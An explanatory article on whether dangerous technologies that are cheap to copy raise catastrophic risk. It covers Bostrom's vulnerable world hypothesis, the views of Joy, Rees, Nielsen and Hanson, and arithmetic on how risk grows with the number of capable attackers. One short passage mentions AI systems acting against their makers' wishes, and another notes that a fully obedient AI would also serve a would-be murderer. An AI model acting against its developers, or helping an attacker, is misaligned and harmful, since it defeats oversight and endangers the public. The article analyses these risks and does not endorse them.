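# Whether dangerous technologies that can be copied cheaply, in secret and outside state control raise the overall risk

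## The claim, its parts and its origins

In international security, proliferation usually means the spread of weapons from one state to another. Since the 1980s, some engineers, scientists and lawyers have worried about destructive technologies spreading to private people and small groups. They claim that catastrophe becomes more likely when people outside any government's control can copy such a technology cheaply and in secret, and that the benefits of wider access may not make up for the added danger.

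The claim concerns technologies comparable in force to nuclear weapons, the usual contrast, but without the same barriers to building them. Nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group has ever built one, which most people attribute to the expense, the size of the plants and government control of the material. Proponents of the claim have had in mind engineered organisms, attacks on computer networks, machines that build other machines and, more recently, artificial intelligence, both as a danger in itself and as something that could make the other dangers easier to copy.

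### Three properties that come apart

A technology is cheap to copy when another working copy costs a small fraction of what the first one did. A vaccine, for example, may take ten years of research to develop, but each additional dose then costs very little. Vaccines are, however, made openly in licensed factories that are subject to inspection.

A technology can be developed in secret without being cheap to copy or outside state control. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from the American public although it employed well over a hundred thousand people. But the government ran it, and the second bomb needed its own supply of scarce and very expensive material.

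Copying is outside state control when people do it without any government's permission or supervision and no government can reliably stop them. In the 1960s, pirate radio stations broadcast pop music to Britain from ships anchored in international waters. Millions of people listened, so the broadcasts were not secret, and the stations were not cheap to copy because a second station needed a second ship. In 1967 Parliament made it a crime to help the stations, but Radio Caroline was still on the air the next year.

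A song on a compact disc can be copied cheaply, in secret and outside state control, but copying it endangers no one. Showing that a technology has these properties therefore does not show that it is dangerous. The properties also come in degrees. An open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, costs almost nothing to download but still needs suitable hardware to run.

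### Two senses of "balance"

Saying that such a technology shifts the balance toward risk can mean that the technology makes catastrophe more likely (the risk sense). It can also mean that the technology increases expected harm by more than expected benefit (the net-harm sense). Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added together, and expected benefit is calculated the same way.

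Let *p* be the yearly probability of a catastrophe while few people have the technology, *q* the probability once many do, *D* the damage a catastrophe would do, *h* the change in smaller harms and *b* the change in benefits. In the risk sense, the claim requires only that *q* > *p*. In the net-harm sense, it requires that (*q* − *p*)*D* + *h* > *b*.

The claim can be true in one sense and false in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wider access raises the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. That adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. If the same access brings cheaper medicines that save 50,000 lives a year, the claim is true in the risk sense but false in the net-harm sense. If the disaster would instead kill a billion people, the added toll is a million expected deaths a year and the claim is true in both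 senses, even though the technology is no more widespread and no more likely to be misused. Whether the claim is true in the net-harm sense can therefore depend almost entirely on *D*, the quantity that is hardest to estimate from experience. The claim can also be true in the net-harm sense but false in the risk sense. For example, cheap software for petty fraud might do more harm than good without making any catastrophe more likely.

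The comparison is between wide and narrow access to the same technology. Licensed makers could supply much of the technology's benefit even under narrow access, as they do with vaccines, so *b* includes only the extra benefit from wide access.

People on both sides of the argument accept that the benefits of these technologies may be large. At an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Confronting National Security Threats in the Technology Age* (2015), the Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum, who had just co-written a book about the dangers, said that technology does far more good than bad. An essay from the Washington think tank AEI argues that the forces that let individuals do mass harm also produce new medicines and inventions, and that a society that tried to control those forces through surveillance could lose these gains without becoming safe.

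### The argument in six premises

Laid out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Some technology lets a small group do mass harm.
2. Copies of it become cheap.
3. Copying can go unseen.
4. Some of those who gain access have both the skill and the wish to use it.
5. Defence does not keep pace.
6. States cannot close the gap at an acceptable cost.

Therefore the balance shifts toward risk.

The size of the group matters in premise 1 because the need for accomplices is a safeguard. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024), a page by a research group that collects arguments about existential risk from AI, includes the argument that large projects have always needed many workers, which has held back projects, such as mass killing, that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. A technology that a handful of people can use removes this obstacle.

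Premise 2 concerns the number of capable actors, meaning people or groups able to carry out a destructive act with the technology, whether or not they wish to. Only premise 4 requires that they wish to. It also requires skill, because someone can own a copy of something without being able to use it. Premise 3 concerns signatures, meaning the purchases, power use, staff or waste by which outsiders might notice an activity. It mainly supports premise 6, because police cannot stop an activity they have not detected, although detection does not guarantee that they can stop it, as the radio ships showed.

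Premise 5 concerns the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to prevent or absorb the attack. If a new tool makes defence easier by as much as it makes attack easier, more attackers need not mean more damage. Premise 6 contains two claims, because the word "acceptable" covers both what states can do and what they ought to do. States might be incapable of preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. Or they might be capable of it, but only by giving up more liberty or risking tyranny more than people ought to accept. Someone who finds the surveillance acceptable can agree with the defenders of premise 6 on every question of fact and still reject it.

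Even if we grant all six premises, the conclusion follows only in the risk sense, and only if wide access does not make some other catastrophe less likely, for instance by helping people resist a murderous government. The net-harm sense needs a further premise about benefits. The premises also don't establish how large the increase in risk is. AI Impacts raises this objection to several similar arguments, which identify an effect but leave its strength open. An increase from one in a million to two in a million would satisfy the conclusion, but hardly anyone would change a law because of it.

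### Where the argument came from

People feared machines that copy themselves before anyone made this argument. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) lists writers who voiced that fear in every decade from the 1910s onward. The American engineer Eric Drexler gave it a technical form in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, or building things molecule by molecule. He imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that could make almost anything, including more assemblers. This gave the present argument the idea of a powerful technology whose copies cost almost nothing because the first machine builds the second. Freitas and Merkle also credit Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for self-copying systems at the molecular scale.

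Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a wide public with *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine *Wired* (Joy, 2000). He argued that destruction would come to depend on knowledge rather than large facilities. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to be large. He wrote of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Companies were developing all three for sale, so the work could not be confined to secret government laboratories as nuclear weapons work had been in 1945.

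Most of the six premises are already in Joy's essay. On cheap copying, he wrote that the United States gave up biological weapons because they took enormous effort to create and would then be easy to duplicate. On defence, he discussed Drexler's proposal for a protective shield of benign nanomachines and objected that the shield might attack living things, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue the knowledge behind them, and conceded that checking compliance would require people to give up some privacy.

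However, Joy conflated two kinds of copying. An organism that multiplies after its release makes a single attack larger, even if there is only one attacker, while a method that people pass on to each other increases the number of attackers. Premise 2 is about the second kind. Joy also did little to show that knowledge would be enough, as he asserted. His forecast for nanotechnology was too early, since he thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years and it had not happened by 2020.

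The British astronomer Martin Rees shifted attention to who the attackers would be. According to The Spectator (2003), Rees expected in *Our Final Century* (2003) that the new threats would come less from governments, even rogue ones, than from individuals and small groups with advanced technology. He later wrote in Edge, an online magazine of ideas, that a secret hydrogen bomb is hard to make, while millions of people will have the means to misuse technologies that also have peaceful uses. The book gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, counting accidents as well as deliberate harm. Rees also offered a $1,000 bet, described in The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered organisms would kill a million people by 2020. Because an accident in a government laboratory would have won him the bet,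 it is a poor test of any claim about private attackers.

Benjamin Wittes, a writer on national security law, came to the subject while studying computer security and biosecurity at the same time. He noticed that the two sets of experts were having the same debate, each as though the other did not exist. In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Wittes and Blum treated networked computers, biotechnology and robotics as a single class, "technologies of mass empowerment", and asked what happens to a state when it can no longer provide the protection for which its citizens gave up some liberty. They argue that because the power to attack is becoming universal and distance no longer limits it, no single state can fully protect its people. At the Brookings event, Blum estimated roughly that a country once had to guard against about 192 other countries and now, taken to the extreme, must also guard against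 hundreds of thousands of organisations and seven billion people.

That count covers possible attackers, most of whom will never attack anyone, and it doesn't show whether states or individuals gain more. Pringle, reviewing *The Future of Violence* in a US Air Force journal, took the book to show power moving dramatically from the state to the individual. Blum herself was more cautious at the launch, saying that states might turn out to gain the most from new technology and that the question was still open. The balance of power between states and citizens is also distinct from the overall risk, since a government could grow weaker relative to its citizens without any catastrophe becoming more likely.

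Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, took up the same theme in *An Irresistible Force Meets a Moveable Object* (Danzig, 2017), written for the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum. He added that terrorist groups and global corporations owe their new power to the same technology, and that governments have lost much of their control over its development. He cites an industry estimate that the US government made up 90% of the world market for semiconductors in the early 1980s and 0.5% by 2017. He also cites private currencies such as Bitcoin as a sign that power is moving beyond the state. As evidence of falling costs, he notes that the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $3,970 to $1,245 in nine months of 2015, although this doesn't show that making something dangerous has become cheaper. Danzig's main fear was that if liberal states cannot control destructive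 technologies, frightened citizens may demand authoritarian government.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, restated the argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a 20,000-word essay (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei lists the danger of AI spreading biological and cyber weapons to small actors as one of five risks to civilisation.

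### Three claims it resembles

States may race each other to build dangerous weapons, but Danzig treats this separately, under the growth of foreign power. This is reasonable because governments in a race are few and mostly know who their rivals are, so they can sign treaties or threaten to retaliate. Neither works well against a group that nobody has identified. A race can still increase the danger from private groups, because others may later copy the technology that governments rush to develop.

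Research also causes accidents. Danzig cites a calculation that, over ten years, ten American high-containment laboratories would have a nearly 20% risk of at least one worker catching an infection there. Those laboratories are expensive, known to the authorities and supervised, so the figure doesn't measure the risk from cheap, secret or uncontrolled copying. More copies would mean more places for accidents to happen, but premise 4 is about people who intend harm.

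Finally, AI systems may act against the wishes of the people who made them. Amodei lists this risk separately from misuse by small actors. A single model in one company could act this way even under close government supervision. Solving this problem would not remove the danger of misuse and might in one way increase it, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a murderer, unless its makers have taught it to refuse.

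## The vulnerable world hypothesis and easily made nuclear weapons

Premise 1 is that some technology lets a small group do mass harm. There are no cases at the scale of nuclear weapons, so defenders must argue from technologies that don't exist yet or from ways that existing ones might have turned out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does both in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

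### If fission had been easy

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No such device works, but Szilard could not have known that then.

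Szilard first tries secrecy. He asks the few physicists most likely to have the same idea not to publish, as the real Szilard did. Few of them will agree unless he explains why, but then more people will know the secret. Meanwhile, physics keeps advancing until any inventive science student could work out how to make the weapon.

So he recruits Albert Einstein, and together they convince President Roosevelt. In reality this led to the Manhattan Project. In the counterfactual, the government tries to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, but it can't explain the ban without revealing the secret. Universities close their physics departments, and the unemployed physicists wonder what the danger could be. Some figure it out and tell colleagues to impress them. Somebody who opposes the ban publishes the secret on principle. Bostrom cites a real precedent for this last person. In the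 late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, and the article's author argued that secrecy helped to keep the weapons in production.

A secret known to many people is likely to get out even if each of them is fairly reliable. If 500 people know it and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. Even if they all did, scientists abroad could make the same discovery. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans used theirs. Spies helped, but Bostrom cites a historian's judgement that without them the Soviet bomb would have taken only another year or two.

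The government could try to remove the materials instead. It couldn't eliminate metal, but it could ban glass and seize batteries. Broken glass would still lie all over the landscape, and some people would have hidden their batteries. Bostrom expects the political will for such measures to arrive only after bombs have destroyed a few cities. By then, extortionists, nihilists, people with grudges and people who just want to see what happens would be destroying more. In the version he calls optimistic, the survivors abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and anyone caught with forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build more. The survivors remember how to make the bombs, so the danger returns as soon as they relearn how to make glass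 and generate electricity.

The leaks and the rediscovery are believable because both have happened. But real governments had a choke point, something that every route to a technology needs and few suppliers provide, and the imaginary government has none. Secrets about the bomb got out in the 1940s and again in the 1970s, but the material needed to build one stayed scarce and under guard.

### What the hypothesis states

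Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

The semi-anarchic default condition is a world with three features. First, states can't monitor people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Murders, for example, happen in every state even though all states forbid them. Second, global governance is too limited to reliably solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely across a large population of people and states. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic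 residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom notes that this death toll, as a share of population, is more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, and that the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less, with most of the loss recovered within a few years. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, such as far more surveillance or a world government, and he thinks that would happen well before everyone's life was at stake.

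The hypothesis and premise 1 can each be true without the other. An attack by a small group that killed 100,000 people would be enough for premise 1 but far short of the devastation Bostrom has in mind. His hypothesis could be true even if no small group ever gained much power, because he counts several routes to devastation. The one relevant to the present argument is the Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so, as they might if whoever launched nuclear weapons first would survive unharmed. In Type-2b, a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, people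 use a technology in good faith, but it carries a hidden danger and causes devastation by accident.

Only Type-1 vulnerabilities depend on unusual motives. The other types can arise from ordinary ones, as when people drive cars or governments fear a first strike. Very few people would want to blow up a city if doing so would also do them great harm, so the danger arises when so many people are able to do it that some of those few are bound to be among them. Near misses between the superpowers during the Cold War may therefore support the hypothesis as a whole, but they don't support premise 1.

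Disaster is still not certain. A vulnerability begins when someone makes the discovery, and it ends if people later find an affordable protection or lose the ability to build the weapon. Civilisation could also leave the default condition, which is why Bostrom discusses surveillance and global governance.

### How ease trades off against destructiveness

A technology can create a Type-1 vulnerability by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. If each attack does damage *d* and devastation begins at a total of *T*, attackers have to succeed roughly *T*/*d* times. When each attack does more damage, fewer need to succeed, so attacks can be harder to carry out and still pose as much risk.

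Bostrom ranks three imaginary cases. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. One such bomb would not devastate civilisation, and a single person would struggle to take hundreds of them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But hundreds of people could each destroy one city for their own reasons, without coordinating or even knowing about one another.

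In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky, low-yield bomb. He thinks this might not quite count as a civilisational vulnerability, since most cities could well escape, although the threat from a well-funded terrorist organisation would grow substantially. Rough arithmetic supports him. If each bomb killed 100,000 people (an invented figure), killing 15% of humanity would take about 12,000 bombs and 60,000 bomb-makers. All five members of each team would have to be willing to go through with it and keep quiet for a year without the police noticing them. After the first few explosions, everybody would be looking for such teams. But far fewer bombs might be enough to reach the economic threshold, since people would flee the cities, so this scenario is closer to being a civilisational vulnerability than the death toll alone suggests.

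The third case, "moderately easy bio-doom", keeps the five people and the year of work but replaces the bomb with a biological agent that can kill billions after one release, so only one team has to succeed once. Failed attempts, arrests and public alarm reduce the number of explosions in the nuclear case, but here they help only if they stop every team, and there may be no earlier, smaller attack to learn from. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to do this would reduce Type-1 risk by far less than half.

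The last two cases involve the same skill, labour and time, and differ only in *d*. Anyone who doubts that a single release by semi-skilled people could ever kill billions can therefore accept all of Bostrom's reasoning about the third case and still think the case describes nothing real.

### Whether it would have happened already

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) argues that dangerous new weapons generally come from searches guided by better understanding, so the fact that chance has not produced one is weak evidence about what research will find. His argument answers the objection that if mass destruction could be truly easy, somebody or something would have stumbled on it by now. People make a similar objection about ice-nine, the fictional form of water that freezes any other water it touches. If ice-nine were possible, chance would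 supposedly have produced it at some point in the Earth's history. Nielsen doesn't think ice-nine is likely to exist, but water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random jostling have tried only a minute fraction of them, and a person who understood water deeply would not search at random.

That deals with chance, but people have also searched deliberately for centuries without finding a black ball. A possible reply is that we couldn't have observed anything else. Max Tegmark and Bostrom raise this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) for physical disasters that would destroy a whole planet. Our being alive does not seem to rule out that such disasters sterilise the average region of the cosmos every 10,000 years. Our region may have been extremely lucky, and nobody is left to keep records in the unlucky ones.

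The reply works much less well for the vulnerable world hypothesis, because Bostrom set his threshold so far below extinction. If some earlier invention had killed 15% of humanity, the survivors would know about it. The absence of any such catastrophe is therefore evidence that the technologies discovered so far are not black balls. It is evidence about future technologies only to the extent that they resemble past ones, and Nielsen's point about directed search gives some reason to think that they may not.

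### Possibility and likelihood

The thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons shows what would follow if they had been easy to make. It doesn't tell us how likely it is that any other technology is as destructive and as easy to make, and people can imagine a catastrophe of any size. Nielsen grants that speculation alone isn't very convincing. His main answer is that great destructive power has looked absurd before. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, but to find the bomb plausible he would have needed physics that hardly anyone had suspected a few decades earlier.

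Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary ones. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that would spread across the sands and consume everything in its path. Until then, the idea would seem ridiculous to them. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. He adds that no law requires destructive force to be expensive. By his calculation, the energy released by a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive.

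These examples are good evidence that experts can overlook destructive power, but much weaker evidence that such power will be easy to use. Fission was among the biggest surprises in physics, and it came with a choke point. The fire on the magnesium planet is easy to start because Nielsen designed the planet that way. The argument lacks a real discovery that was both devastating and easy to use. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) acknowledges that nobody yet knows of any "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity or come close to it, though he thinks some foreseeable technologies are plausible candidates.

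Ordinary experiments can't settle whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The most direct way to show that a recipe for ruin exists would be to find one, but even that wouldn't prove that civilisations almost inevitably come to grief. Failing to find one would prove little either, since the hypothesis covers every technology that anyone might ever develop. Nielsen admits that scientists, himself included, feel tempted to prove that such things are possible, and urges them to resist. This makes the hypothesis awkward to defend. When Nielsen (2026) published the text of a talk on these dangers in *Which Future?*, he cut the section on specific pandemic agents, remarking that critics can call such a discussion too vague without the details and irresponsible with them.

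Nielsen also describes an opposing view, the "friendly world hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the default condition persists. This is stronger than denying Bostrom's hypothesis. A world in which some invention gave civilisation a 50% chance of devastation would not fit Bostrom's definition, since devastation would not be extremely likely, but hardly anyone would call it friendly. Nielsen thinks that many enthusiasts for technology assume the friendly world without arguing for it, as he says he did for most of his life. The assumption made sense while even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult, but he thinks the past hundred years of science ought to have shaken it. He suspects that people's answers depend largely on their training, since a physicist who has watched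 simple rules produce shocking results will expect more such results than an economist will. If he is right, the confidence of either camp is poor evidence of which hypothesis is true.

### Whether small groups are becoming more destructive

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson responds to an early version of Bostrom's paper by asking for data. Many people in the technology world had been saying that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, aircraft and computers, but Hanson had not seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of these. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal different weapons could be in theory. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon scored about the same per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed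 large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

The writer Kevin Kelly, in *Myth of the Lone Villain* (2012), goes further, proposing as a law that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He asked weapons experts for the most people a single person could kill, and their answers stayed in the hundreds. For groups, he divides the number of deaths by the number of participants. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 150 people per hijacker, and the atomic bombs killed about one person for each of the 130,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project. Kelly attributes this to the need for accomplices, who may refuse.

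The figure for individuals is a real problem for the claim that technology has already given lone attackers the power of armies. The Manhattan Project ratio is a weaker objection, because it attributes all the work of inventing the bomb to its first two uses, whereas premise 2 concerns the cheap copies that come afterwards. If a thousand people spend ten years developing a technology that one person can then copy in a week, the developers' reluctance offers no protection against that person. Kelly has since updated his essay to consider whether cheap superhuman AI could replace the helpers a lone villain needs. He allows that it may, but expects society to use the same AI to identify and block the villain.

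Hanson recognises that Bostrom never claimed there was a trend. The hypothesis doesn't need one, because a single black ball could follow centuries of flat data. Hanson's objection therefore doesn't damage the hypothesis, but the hypothesis also lacks the support that a rising trend would have given it. The missing data should trouble anyone who believes premise 1 because small groups are visibly growing more dangerous. It needn't trouble someone who believes the premise because of what science might discover next, though that person can't offer a sceptic much evidence.

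### Reasoning from extreme cases

Hanson also worries that very unlikely scenarios with extreme outcomes may be a poor guide to policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, because such scenarios exist on both sides. Bostrom describes extreme dangers as reasons for more government, but other people can describe extreme dangers that come from too much of it. Bostrom writes that he will say almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance, partly because they are already well known. Hanson objects that anyone who looks for unfamiliar advantages in stronger governance should also look for unfamiliar drawbacks.

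The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. Luck is notoriously hard to prove in science, he writes, and blind draws are a very crude model of invention, since each technology develops from related ones by steps that engineers can trace. He would map the possible technologies in advance, find the dangerous ones and leave them alone. Bostrom accepts part of this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and he favours slowing dangerous lines of research relative to protective ones. But a map of dangerous technologies would also help anyone who wanted to build one. Nielsen suspects that merely naming such a technology can do much to bring it about, and thinks that early warnings about AI inspired several founders of the leading AI companies.

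Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The objections above don't refute this modest claim, since they mostly show how little evidence there is either way. Nielsen has come to think that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time, with its current technologies and institutions, than whether the hypothesis is true. On his account, the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he says, bioengineering had made world-changing destruction plausibly available to smaller actors at much lower cost. Hanson wanted to see the data for this last step.

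## How risk depends on the number and strength of capable actors

Even without the data that Hanson wanted, arithmetic can show how the danger would grow if more people became capable of an attack, and which assumptions matter most. Some change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

### The chance that at least one actor succeeds

Let *N* be the number of capable actors, and let *p* now be the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year. That chance is small because the person has to want to attack, keep at it for long enough, and get past the police and any other defences. The chance that this person causes no catastrophe is 1 − *p*. If the actors are independent, so that one person's success or failure has no bearing on anyone else's, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe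 in the year is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose *p* is one in a million. With 10,000 capable actors, the yearly risk is about 1%. With 100,000 it is 9.5%, with a million it is 63%, and with ten million a catastrophe is practically certain. As long as *N* times *p* is well below one, the risk is almost exactly *N* times *p*, so doubling the number of actors doubles the risk. After that the risk grows more slowly, because it cannot exceed 100%. A million actors would cause one catastrophe a year on average, but the yearly risk is 63% rather than 100% because some years would have two or three catastrophes and others none. Even a yearly risk of 1% means about a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years.

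Bostrom reasons similarly about easily made nuclear weapons. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. If everyone alive could destroy a city, civilisation could not survive that many attackers. But if only 100,000 people could do it, and they were no more malicious than anyone else, the expected number of attackers at a rate of one in a million would be 0.1.

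When actors have different values of *p* but all are small, the risk depends almost entirely on their sum. If 100,000 people each have a *p* of one in a million, the risk is 9.5%. It stays at 9.5% if the technology then spreads to 900,000 more people who would never attack anyone, because *N* rises tenfold while the average *p* falls by nine-tenths. Critics of the argument can fairly say that newcomers may be clumsier or better behaved than the people who had the technology first. The risk would then grow more slowly than the number of actors, but it would not fall, because the original actors would still be there. Wider access would reduce the risk only if it made the existing actors less likely to succeed, for example by alarming governments into preparing or by giving defenders better tools.

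Independence is a more doubtful assumption, because people who copy the same technology also copy its flaws. Suppose a million people have the same design, and there is only a 10% chance that it works at all. If it works, each of them has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The average *p* is still one in a million, but the risk of at least one catastrophe in the first year is about 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if their chances were independent. The risk also stops accumulating after that, since a design that doesn't work this year won't work next year either. But if the design does work, the expected number of catastrophes is about ten a year.

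Attackers may also imitate one another. Bostrom expects that if one person destroyed a city, the idea would become so prominent that others would be more likely to do the same. In that case *p* would change over time, and an estimate based on the years before the first attack would be too low for the years after it.

### Why halving the number of willing attackers may change little

Bostrom thinks that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass devastation, would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5% or 10%. The reduction should be 50% if the risk is small and rises in proportion to the number of these people.

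Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It could be about 1,200 if each attack killed a million people, or two if each killed a billion. He suggests that a new weapon that let an average person kill at least a million people might just as easily let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. This spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold range of deaths is equally likely. The number of attackers needed is then as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000.

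Suppose the number of attackers needed to bring down civilisation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, and that 1,000 willing and capable attackers exist. Civilisation is then certain to fall. Halving the attackers to 500 saves it only if more than 500 are needed. The range from 500 to 1,000 covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of the scale's 3 orders of magnitude, so the chance that halving makes a difference is 0.30/3, or 10%. In general, if the number needed could lie anywhere across *k* orders of magnitude, halving the attackers lowers the probability of devastation by 0.30/*k*. For *k* = 6, that is 5 percentage points.

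A fall of 10 percentage points is a 10% cut in risk only if devastation was almost certain to begin with, as it is by definition in a Type-1 vulnerability. If the probability started at 50%, the same fall would cut the risk by a fifth. The result also depends heavily on the logarithmic scale. If every whole number from 1 to 1,000 were equally likely, halving the number of attackers would save civilisation half the time. A logarithmic scale is a sensible way to express ignorance about a quantity that could vary a thousandfold, but Bostrom has no data showing that it is right here.

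Halving the number of actors does so little in his calculation because there are probably far more attackers than are needed. The compound formula gives the same pattern. If each actor has a one-in-a-million chance, going from ten million actors to five million lowers the yearly risk only from 99.995% to 99.3%, while going from 10,000 to 5,000 lowers it from 1% to 0.5%. So efforts to screen out or dissuade dangerous people are most useful before a technology has spread. Bostrom accepts this, writing that in the first few years perhaps only specialists in a certain type of laboratory could use a new biological weapon, and that closer screening of applicants for those jobs could then reduce the risk substantially.

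### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

A hobbyist and a government laboratory each count as one actor in *N*, although they differ enormously in what they can do. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many people with few resources or the handful with a great deal pose the larger biological threat. They describe an attack as a chain of steps, and the actor has to pass every one. The chance of passing each step follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply for those in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest. Power follows a power law, so the number of actors falls by a constant factor each time power rises by a constant factor. For example, if actors with ten times the power were a hundred times rarer, those with a hundred times the power would be ten thousand times rarer.

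In an example with invented numbers, a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any step, and 100 strong actors each have a 90% chance. Each actor tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes among 1,000,000 weak actors | Expected successes among 100 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 81 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 6 | 1 | 53 |

Every extra step eliminates nine-tenths of the remaining weak actors but only a tenth of the strong ones, so after the fifth step more strong actors than weak ones remain. The full curves in Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* show the same pattern. If an attack does happen, it probably comes from a strong actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

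A technology that is cheap to copy can therefore add to the danger in two ways. It raises the number of people who try, and if the copy comes ready to use, it reduces the number of steps they must complete. In the example, cutting the steps from six to two raises total successes from about 54 to more than 10,000 with the same number of actors. Modest help with every step also compounds. If weak actors facing six steps had a 20% chance at each instead of 10%, their expected successes would rise from 1 to 64.

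The example assumes that passing one step has no bearing on passing the next, which probably overstates how well the defences work. People who get through a difficult step are likely to be more skilled and patient than average, so they have a better chance of passing the next one. In the extreme case, the same 10% of weak actors could pass every step, and 100,000 of them would succeed however long the chain was. Multiplying average pass rates along a chain will therefore usually understate the danger from weak actors.

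Steps can also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step then does most to limit who succeeds. Suppose a million weak actors each had a 90% chance at each of five steps and a one-in-a-million chance at the sixth. The expected number of successes would be about 0.6. A tool that made the five easier steps certain would raise it only to 1.

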